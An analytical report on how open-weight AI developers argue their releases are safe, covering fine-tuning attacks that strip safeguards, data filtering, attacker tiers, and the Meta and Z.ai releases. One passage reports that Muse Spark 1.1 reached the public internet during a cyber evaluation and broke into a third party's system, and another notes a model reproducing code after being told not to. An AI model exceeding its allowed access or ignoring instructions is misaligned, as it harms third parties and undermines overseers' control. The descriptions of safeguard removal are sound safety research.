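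They also tested two of the defences against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, and tuned the defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of both defences still ended at 0.82 or higher. A developer could therefore truthfully report that Booster removes nearly 90% of the harm or that it does almost nothing, depending on the attack budget.

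Attacks that need less computation can also undermine these claims. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers have broken leading "unlearning" methods, which try to make a trained model forget a subject, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that defences against fine-tuning remain open to simpler attacks that involve no training, as long as the harmful knowledge is still in the model. Its proposed remedy, safety training that anticipates one of these attacks, made both that attack and fine-tuning less effective. A claim that a model resists thousands of training steps is weak evidence of safety unless someone has also tested attacks that involve no training.

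### Leaving the knowledge out

If simple attacks work because the knowledge is in the weights, a developer could try to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions.

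The filtering targeted knowledge related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents, and the strictest filter dropped all of them. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the main model. A complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

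The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target subject than the unfiltered model but did equally well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what the defences applied after pretraining could withstand.

That is the best result on record for this kind of defence, but the attack tested was still cheap. The 300 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training text. If the attack cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues suggest, OpenAI's assumed attacker, with a budget in the millions, could spend over ten thousand times as much. Attacking a model the size of gpt-oss-120b would cost more than attacking these small models, but probably not enough to close that gap. The experiment does not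 show what would happen at the larger budget.

The result looks stronger in terms of the data an attacker needs. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is the length of more than two thousand books. An attacker has to find that text, and some of the most dangerous knowledge is hard to find in print. But O'Brien and colleagues used only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and a lot of ordinary virology is in the open literature. The strength of this barrier therefore depends on which facts an attacker lacks.

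The filtered models failed most clearly when the researchers gave them the missing information. A model that has not learned a fact can still read a document containing it and use it in its answer, so anyone who connects the model to a search engine can get around the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues added a second defence, circuit breaking, which trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. This helped against supplied documents, but none of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined supplied documents with fine-tuning.

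Filtering may still help against people with an internet connection. Human experts are better than novices at finding and judging technical information, and the same may be true of models. A model without background in a field might search for the wrong thing or miss errors in a source. Casper and colleagues find this plausible but know of no direct test in large models. Such a test seems among the more useful experiments to run, since the value of filtering for a model with search tools depends on the result.

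It is also unclear whether data filtering would work as well on frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of similar size. They trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on a public multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, where random guessing would score 25%. Larger models learn more from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unknown whether these models need more extensive filtering, or whether a capable model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text that passed the filter. OpenAI's much milder filtering of gpt-oss's training data brought no clear safety gain.

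Casper and colleagues conclude from the early studies that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and does much less to prevent general tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so filtering out what helps attackers may also make the model less useful to defenders.

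### Larger models have more to unlock

Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, while OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. They measured dangerous capability in biology by multiplying the share of questions a model answers correctly by the share of harmful requests it complies with. The safety gap is how much this product changes when someone removes the safeguards.

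Suppose a large model answers 70% of the questions correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests. Its score is the product of the two, 0.035. If someone removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.665, a gap of 0.63. For a small model that answers 35% correctly, the same change in compliance produces a gap of 0.315. Removing the refusals works equally well on both models, but the larger model's gap is twice as big because it answers twice as many questions correctly.

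Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 family, with the gap widening from the smallest model they tested, at 1 billion parameters, to the largest, at 405 billion. Their measure probably understates the difference between small and large models. The knowledge questions are multiple choice, so a model that knows nothing but always complies would still score about 0.25, which makes small models look more dangerous than they are. The researchers also acknowledge that they tried only two ways of removing safeguards and used small datasets.

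Experiments on small models can prove only so much about large releases. Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter relatives. If a defence fails equally often on a more knowledgeable model, each failure is worse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that developers estimate the safety gap before deciding how large a model to train.

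Size also protects a model to some extent, because the largest models need expensive hardware to run and fine-tune. According to the framework, misuse of frontier open models will therefore be concentrated among well-resourced actors. That may be true of the first modification, but it is less true of later use, since many hosting companies will run an open model for a fee and a modified copy may run just as well on rented machines.

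### Help from other models

A developer that tests its model carefully before release can still miss capabilities that an attacker later adds with the help of a different model. Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, ICLR 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on outputs from well-guarded hosted models can make it better at harmful tasks. All four open models they tested improved on both measures of answer quality. The improvement was greater when the hosted model was more capable, with no change in the attack. They worked in chemistry and do not know whether the effect is as strong in fields such as biology that may depend more on knowledge.

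This finding weakens any claim that an open model's capabilities are fixed at release. The developer can test the model only with the hosted models that exist at the time, and hosted models will improve while the published weights stay the same. The company running a hosted model cannot solve the problem alone, because its filters check each output separately and cannot detect what someone later builds from the outputs. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest customer checks as one possible defence, and unlearning or planting false information in open models as another. The record of unlearning so far gives little reason to rely on the second.

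### Attacker tiers

Developers can state a budget more easily by choosing from a standard set of attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes four. The last column lists the tests closest to each.

| Attacker | Resources | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software and published tricks; they do not modify weights | Attacks that need no training |
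| Skilled developers | One machine and public fine-tuning tools | Most of the attacks by Hossain and colleagues, and those on filtered models |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can fully retrain the model and build systems around it | OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and compute comparable to a developer's | OpenAI's tests in part, since they included no further pretraining |

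Most of the published evidence therefore concerns the two weaker kinds of attacker, ordinary users and skilled developers. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* divides attackers more finely, rating them separately on AI skill, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money scale has five bands, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, tied to the cost of past attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Large-scale malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI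 simulated falls between $1 million and $10 million.

Rating each attribute separately shows that attackers are often strong in one respect and weak in another. One of the taxonomy's examples is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone and has access to a university laboratory. This person has deep knowledge of microbiology and several months available, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. If a test measured only whether such a person could fine-tune a large model, the result would be reassuring.

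A microbiologist who has no idea how to train a model can download a copy that a professional team has already stripped of its safeguards, even if that team has no interest in biology. Judging the risk by the microbiologist's own skill at modifying models would therefore mislead. When estimating how far someone could modify the weights, the strongest tier of attacker is relevant to every user.

To carry out an attack, people who copy a modified model still need a laboratory, materials and the practical skill to use them. A safety case should therefore assume a strong attacker when assessing how the model could be modified, and a range of weaker attackers when assessing what people could then do with it. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss roughly did this by pairing an expert attacker with a risk threshold based on novices.

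The strongest actors may also have little reason to share their work. A state programme that spent millions improving a model's knowledge of pathogens would probably keep the result to itself. What becomes available to everyone then depends on the strongest attacker who is willing to publish or careless enough to leak. Many people are clearly willing to publish models with refusals removed, since hundreds of such copies of gpt-oss exist. Very few may be willing to publish a model after expensive training in a dangerous speciality, but a developer would need evidence to rely on that, because one release is enough to make such a model public.

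### What sixty failed attacks establish

The number of attempts is the easiest dimension to overlook, because a long run of failures looks like strong evidence. Suppose testers attack a model 60 times, independently, and fail every time. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The largest *p* that fits the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, comes from

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

which gives a *p* of about 4.9%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failures, which gives 5%. The testers can say with reasonable confidence that fewer than one attempt in twenty would succeed, and little more.

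Now suppose the true chance is 0.5%, ten times lower than that bound, and that 1,000 people each try once after release. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 99.3%

and on average about five of them succeed. The testers had little hope of detecting this. With a success rate of 0.5%, sixty attempts would all fail 74% of the time. A thousand attackers is not an extravagant assumption, either. With downloads of gpt-oss-120b running at over three million a month, it would take only one attacker for every 3,000 downloads in a single month.

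To keep the chance of even one success among 1,000 attackers below 1%, the testers would need to show that *p* is no more than about one in 100,000, which by the same method takes roughly 300,000 attempts without a success. No developer will run that many fine-tuning attacks, so repeated testing alone cannot support a claim that nobody will succeed. The developer also needs to explain why attacks fail, for example because the weights lack the necessary knowledge, and to test that explanation.

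The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that attackers succeed or fail independently. If all 1,000 ran the same published tool on the same model, they would mostly succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case the chance of any success would be only 0.5%. The real figure lies between 0.5% and 99.3%, depending on how varied the attackers are. Attackers may also learn from one another's failures, which would raise the success rate over time. But a laboratory's expert testers may be better than the average attacker, in which case their sixty failures are stronger evidence than the formula implies.

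### What a budget is worth two years later

A claim that a model resists a $1 million attack needs a date, because the same attack gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of achieving a given result falls threefold a year. After *t* years, an attack that first cost $1 million costs

$1,000,000 / 3^t

which is about $333,000 after one year, $111,000 after two and $37,000 after three. On the taxonomy's money scale, the attack starts at the boundary between the second-highest band and the middle one. By the third year it has dropped into the $1,000 to $50,000 band, within reach of a group with the budget of an ordinary terrorist plot.

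The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed threefold rate. If costs fell by only a factor of 1.5 a year, the attack would take more than seven years to drop below $50,000. A developer who relies on a cost barrier should state and defend the rate it assumes. The rate may also differ between parts of the budget. Computing gets cheaper and methods improve, but rare data may remain hard to obtain, and laboratory prices do not follow processor prices. Better AI assistants may also reduce the cost of skill by doing work that once needed an expert.

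One response is to build in a margin. If the cost of an attack falls threefold each year, a model that must resist a $1 million attack five years from now would have to resist a $243 million attack today. For most open models, that is far more than the computing cost of training an equally capable model from scratch, so no test could sensibly cover it. Another response is to give the safety case an expiry date, which would tell people when to stop relying on it, although the weights would remain in circulation.

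Falling computing costs also weaken the case against a release, because they make it cheaper to train a similar model from scratch. If costs fell threefold each year, the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b, which cost roughly $4.2 million, would cost about $52,000 four years later. An attacker would still need the know-how and the data, but the published weights would save much less money than they did at first. The added risk from any one release is therefore probably greatest in its first few years, when few others can build an equivalent model and defenders have had the least time to prepare.

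## Meta's open models, from Llama 3 to Muse Glimmer

Meta's safety arguments for its open-weight models differ from OpenAI's for gpt-oss. In 2024 Meta ran trials to test whether Llama 3 helped people plan attacks. In August 2026 it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and rated two of its three main risks as "moderate or lower" because a stronger closed model, Muse Spark, already had that rating. In October it also published the weights of a Muse Spark model.

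### The Llama 3 trials

Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two trials of uplift, which is how much a model helps people beyond what they can do with the internet alone.

In the cyber trial, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, volunteered to try one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices got significantly further with the model. In the weapons trial, pairs of people with low or moderate skill spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with search tools. Experts scored the plans, and the pairs with Llama 3 did not do significantly better. Meta concluded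 that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

These trials measured what people achieved, which is closer to the harm than a model's quiz score. But a written plan is far less than a working weapon, and trials this small can miss a modest effect. The paper also reports no uplift trial of a version fine-tuned for hacking or weapons work, although the release let people make such versions. Meta left fine-tuned versions out again in 2025 when it assessed an open coding model, though it said it intended to try them in future evaluations.

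### Muse Spark and Meta's framework

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept its weights private. By then it was deciding on releases under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced a 2025 policy. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a summary of the older policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some of the outcomes Meta wanted to prevent, including the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low and moderate skill. Under that policy, Meta would classify a model's risk as moderate, high or critical. The summary calls the commitments attached to each class very general.

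Under the newer framework, Meta tests a model's risks in three domains: chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the system. It rates the model before and after applying safeguards, and bases the release decision on the residual risk that the second rating measures. Meta also promised reports explaining each deployment decision and where its tests had fallen short.

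Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found the residual risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities had probably reached the high-risk category before safeguards were applied. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a related version, ties its rating more explicitly to the setting. It rates the risk "moderate or lower" after mitigations for a chat interface within Meta AI, but Meta could not rule out that the risk in chemistry and biology would be high without safeguards.

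Publishing the weights changes the deployment Meta has to rate. Applied consistently, the framework would require an open model's risk to be acceptable without Meta's filters or monitoring, and after modifications that attackers could plausibly afford. This is a much harder condition than the one Muse Spark met in April.

However, the framework's formal requirements may not apply to every open model. Meta applies them to what it defines as "Frontier AI", and it placed Muse Glimmer outside that definition because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed Glimmer "as a matter of prudence".

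### How Meta rated Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. The model has about 30 billion parameters, and a compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Meta made it by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, the first phase of training used the outputs of Muse Spark.

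The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives Glimmer the same rating in all three domains, but on different grounds.

| Domain | Muse Spark before safeguards | Muse Glimmer | Basis for Glimmer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Probably high | Moderate or lower | Tests of Glimmer itself |
| Cybersecurity | Not singled out as high | Moderate or lower | Inferred from Muse Spark |
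| Loss of control | Not singled out as high | Moderate or lower | Inferred from Muse Spark |

The inference in the last two rows has four steps:

1. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.0 as moderate or lower in cybersecurity and loss of control.
2. Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0.
3. A weaker model poses no more risk than a stronger one.
4. Glimmer's risk in these domains is therefore moderate or lower.

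Meta states the first two steps and the conclusion but assumes the third. The general idea is reasonable and saves a lot of testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta has refused to sign, also allows for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one a developer has already assessed.

### Testing the inference

The first step holds for an open model only if Muse Spark received its rating without help from hosted safeguards. In cybersecurity it probably did, since Meta singled out only chemistry and biology as likely to be high before mitigations. But Meta cites Muse Spark's final designation in the card, and an argument about published weights requires the rating from before the safeguards.

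The second step depends on the word "broadly". Meta does not list Muse Spark's scores alongside Glimmer's in the card, and it reports no test of Glimmer's hacking ability. The security company Irregular had already evaluated Muse Spark on multi-stage attack scenarios, which *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes. With a similar test, Meta could have measured Glimmer's hacking ability instead of inferring it.

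A model that is weaker overall can also come close to a much stronger one on a particular skill. Glimmer scored 80.2% on a test of laboratory protocols, against 81.9% for Kimi K3, a far larger open model that beat it by 17 points on molecular biology.

The third step is weaker for loss of control than for hacking, because loss of control depends partly on how a model tends to behave. Meta's measures for loss of control include MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. A smaller model can easily be less honest or worse at following instructions than the one it imitates. But a model that cannot carry out a long plan is unlikely to escape anyone's control, whatever its tendencies, so the smaller model's weakness is still some evidence of safety.

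Fine-tuning raises a more serious problem for the inference. Outsiders could not retrain the Muse Spark that Meta rated, but anyone can retrain Glimmer, so a modified Glimmer would also have to stay below the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on a hacking test, and Muse Spark scores 55 and Glimmer 45. If an attacker's fine-tuning added 10 points, Glimmer would only match Muse Spark and the rating would still hold, but adding 15 would bring it to the threshold. The argument therefore depends on how far Glimmer is below the threshold and how much an attacker can add, and Meta gives neither figure in the card.

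The second figure may be small for hacking, since further training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability in OpenAI's study. This evidence comes from one model, but it makes Meta's conclusion on cybersecurity fairly plausible. OpenAI did not test loss of control in that study, so the result provides little evidence about that risk.

An inferred rating also carries over any mistake in the original. On 5 August, five days before Glimmer's release, Meta disclosed that a later model, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the public internet during a cyber evaluation and broken into a third party's system. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorised reduced guardrails for tests. The incident fell within the two domains where Glimmer's rating is inferred from that of the earlier Muse Spark 1.0.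 It does not refute the 1.0 rating, and Glimmer is a much smaller model. But if Meta ever had to raise the 1.0 rating, it would also have to reconsider Glimmer's, after the weights had already been released.

### Why chemistry and biology needed separate evidence

Meta could not have used the same inference for chemistry and biology, because neither of Muse Spark's risk levels there sets a useful limit on Glimmer's. With safeguards, Muse Spark's risk was moderate or lower, but being weaker than Muse Spark would show only that Glimmer was safe with the same safeguards, which an open model does not have. Without safeguards, Muse Spark's risk was probably high, and a weaker model could still be high-risk.

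Meta tested Glimmer directly instead of attempting this inference. It used six sets of questions about science and laboratory troubleshooting, and compared Glimmer with two open models of similar size and with Kimi K3.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
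| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concludes that releasing Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is about level with models of its size and strictly below larger open ones. This is a marginal-risk argument, and the scores mostly support it. Glimmer trails Kimi K3 on all six tests, though that is the only larger model in the comparison. Averaged over the tests, Glimmer scores about 62%, between Qwen at 60% and Gemma at 65%. Training Glimmer to imitate a teacher with dangerous knowledge does not seem to have given it an unusual amount of that knowledge, except perhaps on laboratory protocols, where it beats the other models of its size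 by more than 4 points.

The table has no human scores, so readers cannot compare Glimmer with a novice or an expert. Meta also assessed the absolute level of risk with a suite of tests on the bottlenecks that would normally stop a real attacker, and again rated the risk as moderate or lower. The card gives no scores for these tests and refers readers to the Muse Spark report for the method. The tests are more relevant to a release decision than the table, but outsiders are less able to check them.

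Meta reports no tests of a fine-tuned Glimmer in any of the three domains, although it offers the full-precision weights for "fine-tuning and research". It trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, rewarded it for following policy and taught it to handle private data, but none of this removes dangerous knowledge. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer together with filters on its inputs and outputs. It strongly recommends that anyone deploying the model add guardrails, which is sensible advice for a business but which an attacker would ignore.

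The missing tests would have taken few resources by Meta's standards. Glimmer is about a quarter of the size of gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI fine-tuned, and Meta already had the test questions. A poor result could have changed the absolute rating, but probably not the comparison with Gemma and Qwen, since an attacker could fine-tune those too.

### Muse Spark Open

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to open the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026). Meta released the weights on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later, as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

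Meta could not argue that this model was weaker than Muse Spark. Instead, its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) argues that Meta gave the model additional safety training, that tests showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, says the extra training was meant to make the model more robust to misuse when it runs "without system guardrails".

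Meta was addressing the right problem, since it recognised that its hosted protections would not apply to copies of the model run elsewhere. But extra training of this kind mainly protects against people who prompt the model, since fine-tuning can undo it. On the day of the release, the PyTorch team announced that its TorchTitan software supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model.

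The announcement does not explain why the chemical and biological risk rating fell. In April, Meta thought that the first Muse Spark had probably reached high risk before safeguards, and version 1.2 is presumably at least as capable. Better tests may since have shown that the model cannot give novices serious help, which would be an inability argument and could still hold after the weights are published. Or the rating may have fallen because the model refuses dangerous requests, in which case it applies only until someone removes the refusals. Meta may also have considered what other open models can already do. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that three Chinese open models beat Muse Spark Open on a coding test, while it beat every listed rival at using software tools. Meta would have to make such a comparison separately for each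 dangerous skill.

The licence bars military and critical infrastructure uses, and companies that sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Meta can enforce such terms against a hosting company. Meta has also withheld its newest system, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. That policy gives defenders some time, but Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 only about two months after launching it as a closed model.

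Meta put detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would follow soon. If outside readers find a serious flaw in the argument, they will find it too late to affect the release.

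## GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay before its weights were published

Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

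Waiting two weeks to publish a model's weights does not make it possible to recall them later. The delay is therefore evidence of safety only if something useful happened during it, such as testing the model, changing it or fixing vulnerable software.

### From the announcement to the weights

Z.ai had released the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Z.ai opened access to GLM-5.3 in steps.

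| When | Who had access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| From 14 August | Customers of Z.ai's own service | Z.ai could screen requests and monitor use |
| From 14 August | Selected security partners | Controlled settings, with sensitive exploit functions that Z.ai withheld from other customers |
| Before the main weights came out | Anyone, for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash | Open weights under the MIT licence |
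| About 28 August | Anyone, for the full model | Open weights under a licence with some conditions |

The delay didn't cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. While the main weights were still on hold, DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had already published Flash, which has 320 billion parameters against the full model's 753 billion. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser, and the model combined them into a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack a system). Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that this took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A developer whose safety case relied on the delay would have to explain why Flash did not need one.

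The full model's licence is stricter than its predecessor's. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that some companies selling the model as a hosted service must undergo a Z.ai security review once their revenue passes a threshold. Like Meta's licence terms, this requirement can bind a hosting company but not someone running a private copy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

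### Z.ai's own scores

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on three cybersecurity tests.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug in open-source software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits, with partial credit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
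| ExploitGym | Build working exploits within six hours (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores in eWeek's Fable column are the same as those of Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model.

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, but CyberGym is the least informative of the three tests about danger. It covers only known bugs, and GLM-5.2 had already scored within seven points of the best closed models on it. The other two tests are closer to what an attacker does. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2, but only about half as many as the closed models.

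Z.ai ran these tests itself. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical analysis of the launch, notes that CyberGym has four difficulty levels, which differ in how much information about the bug the model gets in advance. One older model's success rate rose from about 3% at the hardest level to 17% at the easiest. Z.ai describes its test settings in some detail in the card but does not state the level. Outside results, however, suggest that Z.ai's figures are roughly right. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own version of ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and got 21.4%, close to Z.ai's 24.4%.

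These scores rule out the two arguments OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Z.ai could not claim that GLM-5.3 was unable to help with hacking, and it could not easily claim that the release added little to what open models could already do, since Kimi K3, a leading open rival, scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench. The remaining argument was from outside defence, and Z.ai in effect made it, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and presenting the release as a benefit to defenders.

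### What further training did to GLM-5.2

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with Z.ai's methods and enough computing power could have made similar improvements to a downloaded copy. GLM-5.3 therefore gives an idea of how dangerous a well-resourced actor could have made GLM-5.2.

OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss barely improved the model at hacking, while Z.ai's further training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. The scale of the effort may explain much of this difference. OpenAI used 264 hacking challenges, while Z.ai built so many practice environments that it used AI agents to help construct them. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's finding now looks like weaker support for the assumption that an open model's hacking ability will stay near the level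 its developer measured. Meta's rating of Muse Glimmer depends on a similar assumption.

This comparison is limited because Z.ai built the base model and knows how it was trained, unlike an outsider. The model card also does not include a figure for the computing used. Few attackers would repeat the work anyway, since they can now download the result.

Z.ai at least partly intended the hacking ability that it described as "emergent". According to Axios, the company had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. DeepLearning.AI reported that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose further than Z.ai intended. When this happens, a developer learns how dangerous its model is only through testing, late in the process.

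### Outside evaluations

Government agencies had already tested GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same conclusion on narrow tasks, but found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. It therefore estimated that the model was four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

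Private testers rated GLM-5.2 more highly than government testers did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Those are mostly defensive skills, and the government tests gave more weight to building exploits, which may explain the difference.

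On 17 September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic's results, published twelve days later, are broadly consistent with this. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in the spring, did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done.

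Anthropic's 50 successes make earlier evidence that people were exaggerating the danger of open models look out of date. There was a reasonable case for that view before GLM-5.3's weights came out. DeepLearning.AI cited a joint American and British evaluation in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

GLM-5.3 still has difficulty with longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced computer code from memory after testers had told it not to. This is a reason for some caution about any test built on published bugs, including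 CyberGym, because a model may remember the answer.

### Time to test

Two weeks is long enough for useful tests. Z.ai could have tried worst-case fine-tuning or measured how quickly someone could remove the model's refusals. It could also have asked its security partners how far the model got against real systems.

If Z.ai did any of this, the results are not in the model card. The card reports 16 benchmarks, all measuring capability, with long notes on how Z.ai ran them. It contains no refusal rates, findings from the security partners or tests of a modified version. The technical report it cites is about the earlier GLM-5. Z.ai did publish more than it had for GLM-5.2, for which CAISI noted that the company reported no results on cyber capability, security or safeguards. But a high score on a hacking test is evidence of danger, and the card contains no evidence of safety to weigh against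 it. The framework that Z.ai later co-wrote with Concordia AI does call for worst-case fine-tuning.

The schedule also weakens the case for the tests, whatever they found. Z.ai announced at launch that it would release the weights two weeks later. It may privately have been willing to postpone again or cancel. But unlike OpenAI, which had its High threshold, Z.ai set no public condition that the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

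### Time to patch

The best evidence that the delay was useful is Z.ai's search for vulnerabilities. At launch, Z.ai opened a public ledger of flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The count below is from 18 August, when noze read the ledger, ten days before the weights were due.

| Entry | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 2,436 | 100% |
| Disclosed | 53 | 2% |
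| Under embargo | 2,383 | 98% |
| Critical or high severity | 1,097 | 45% |

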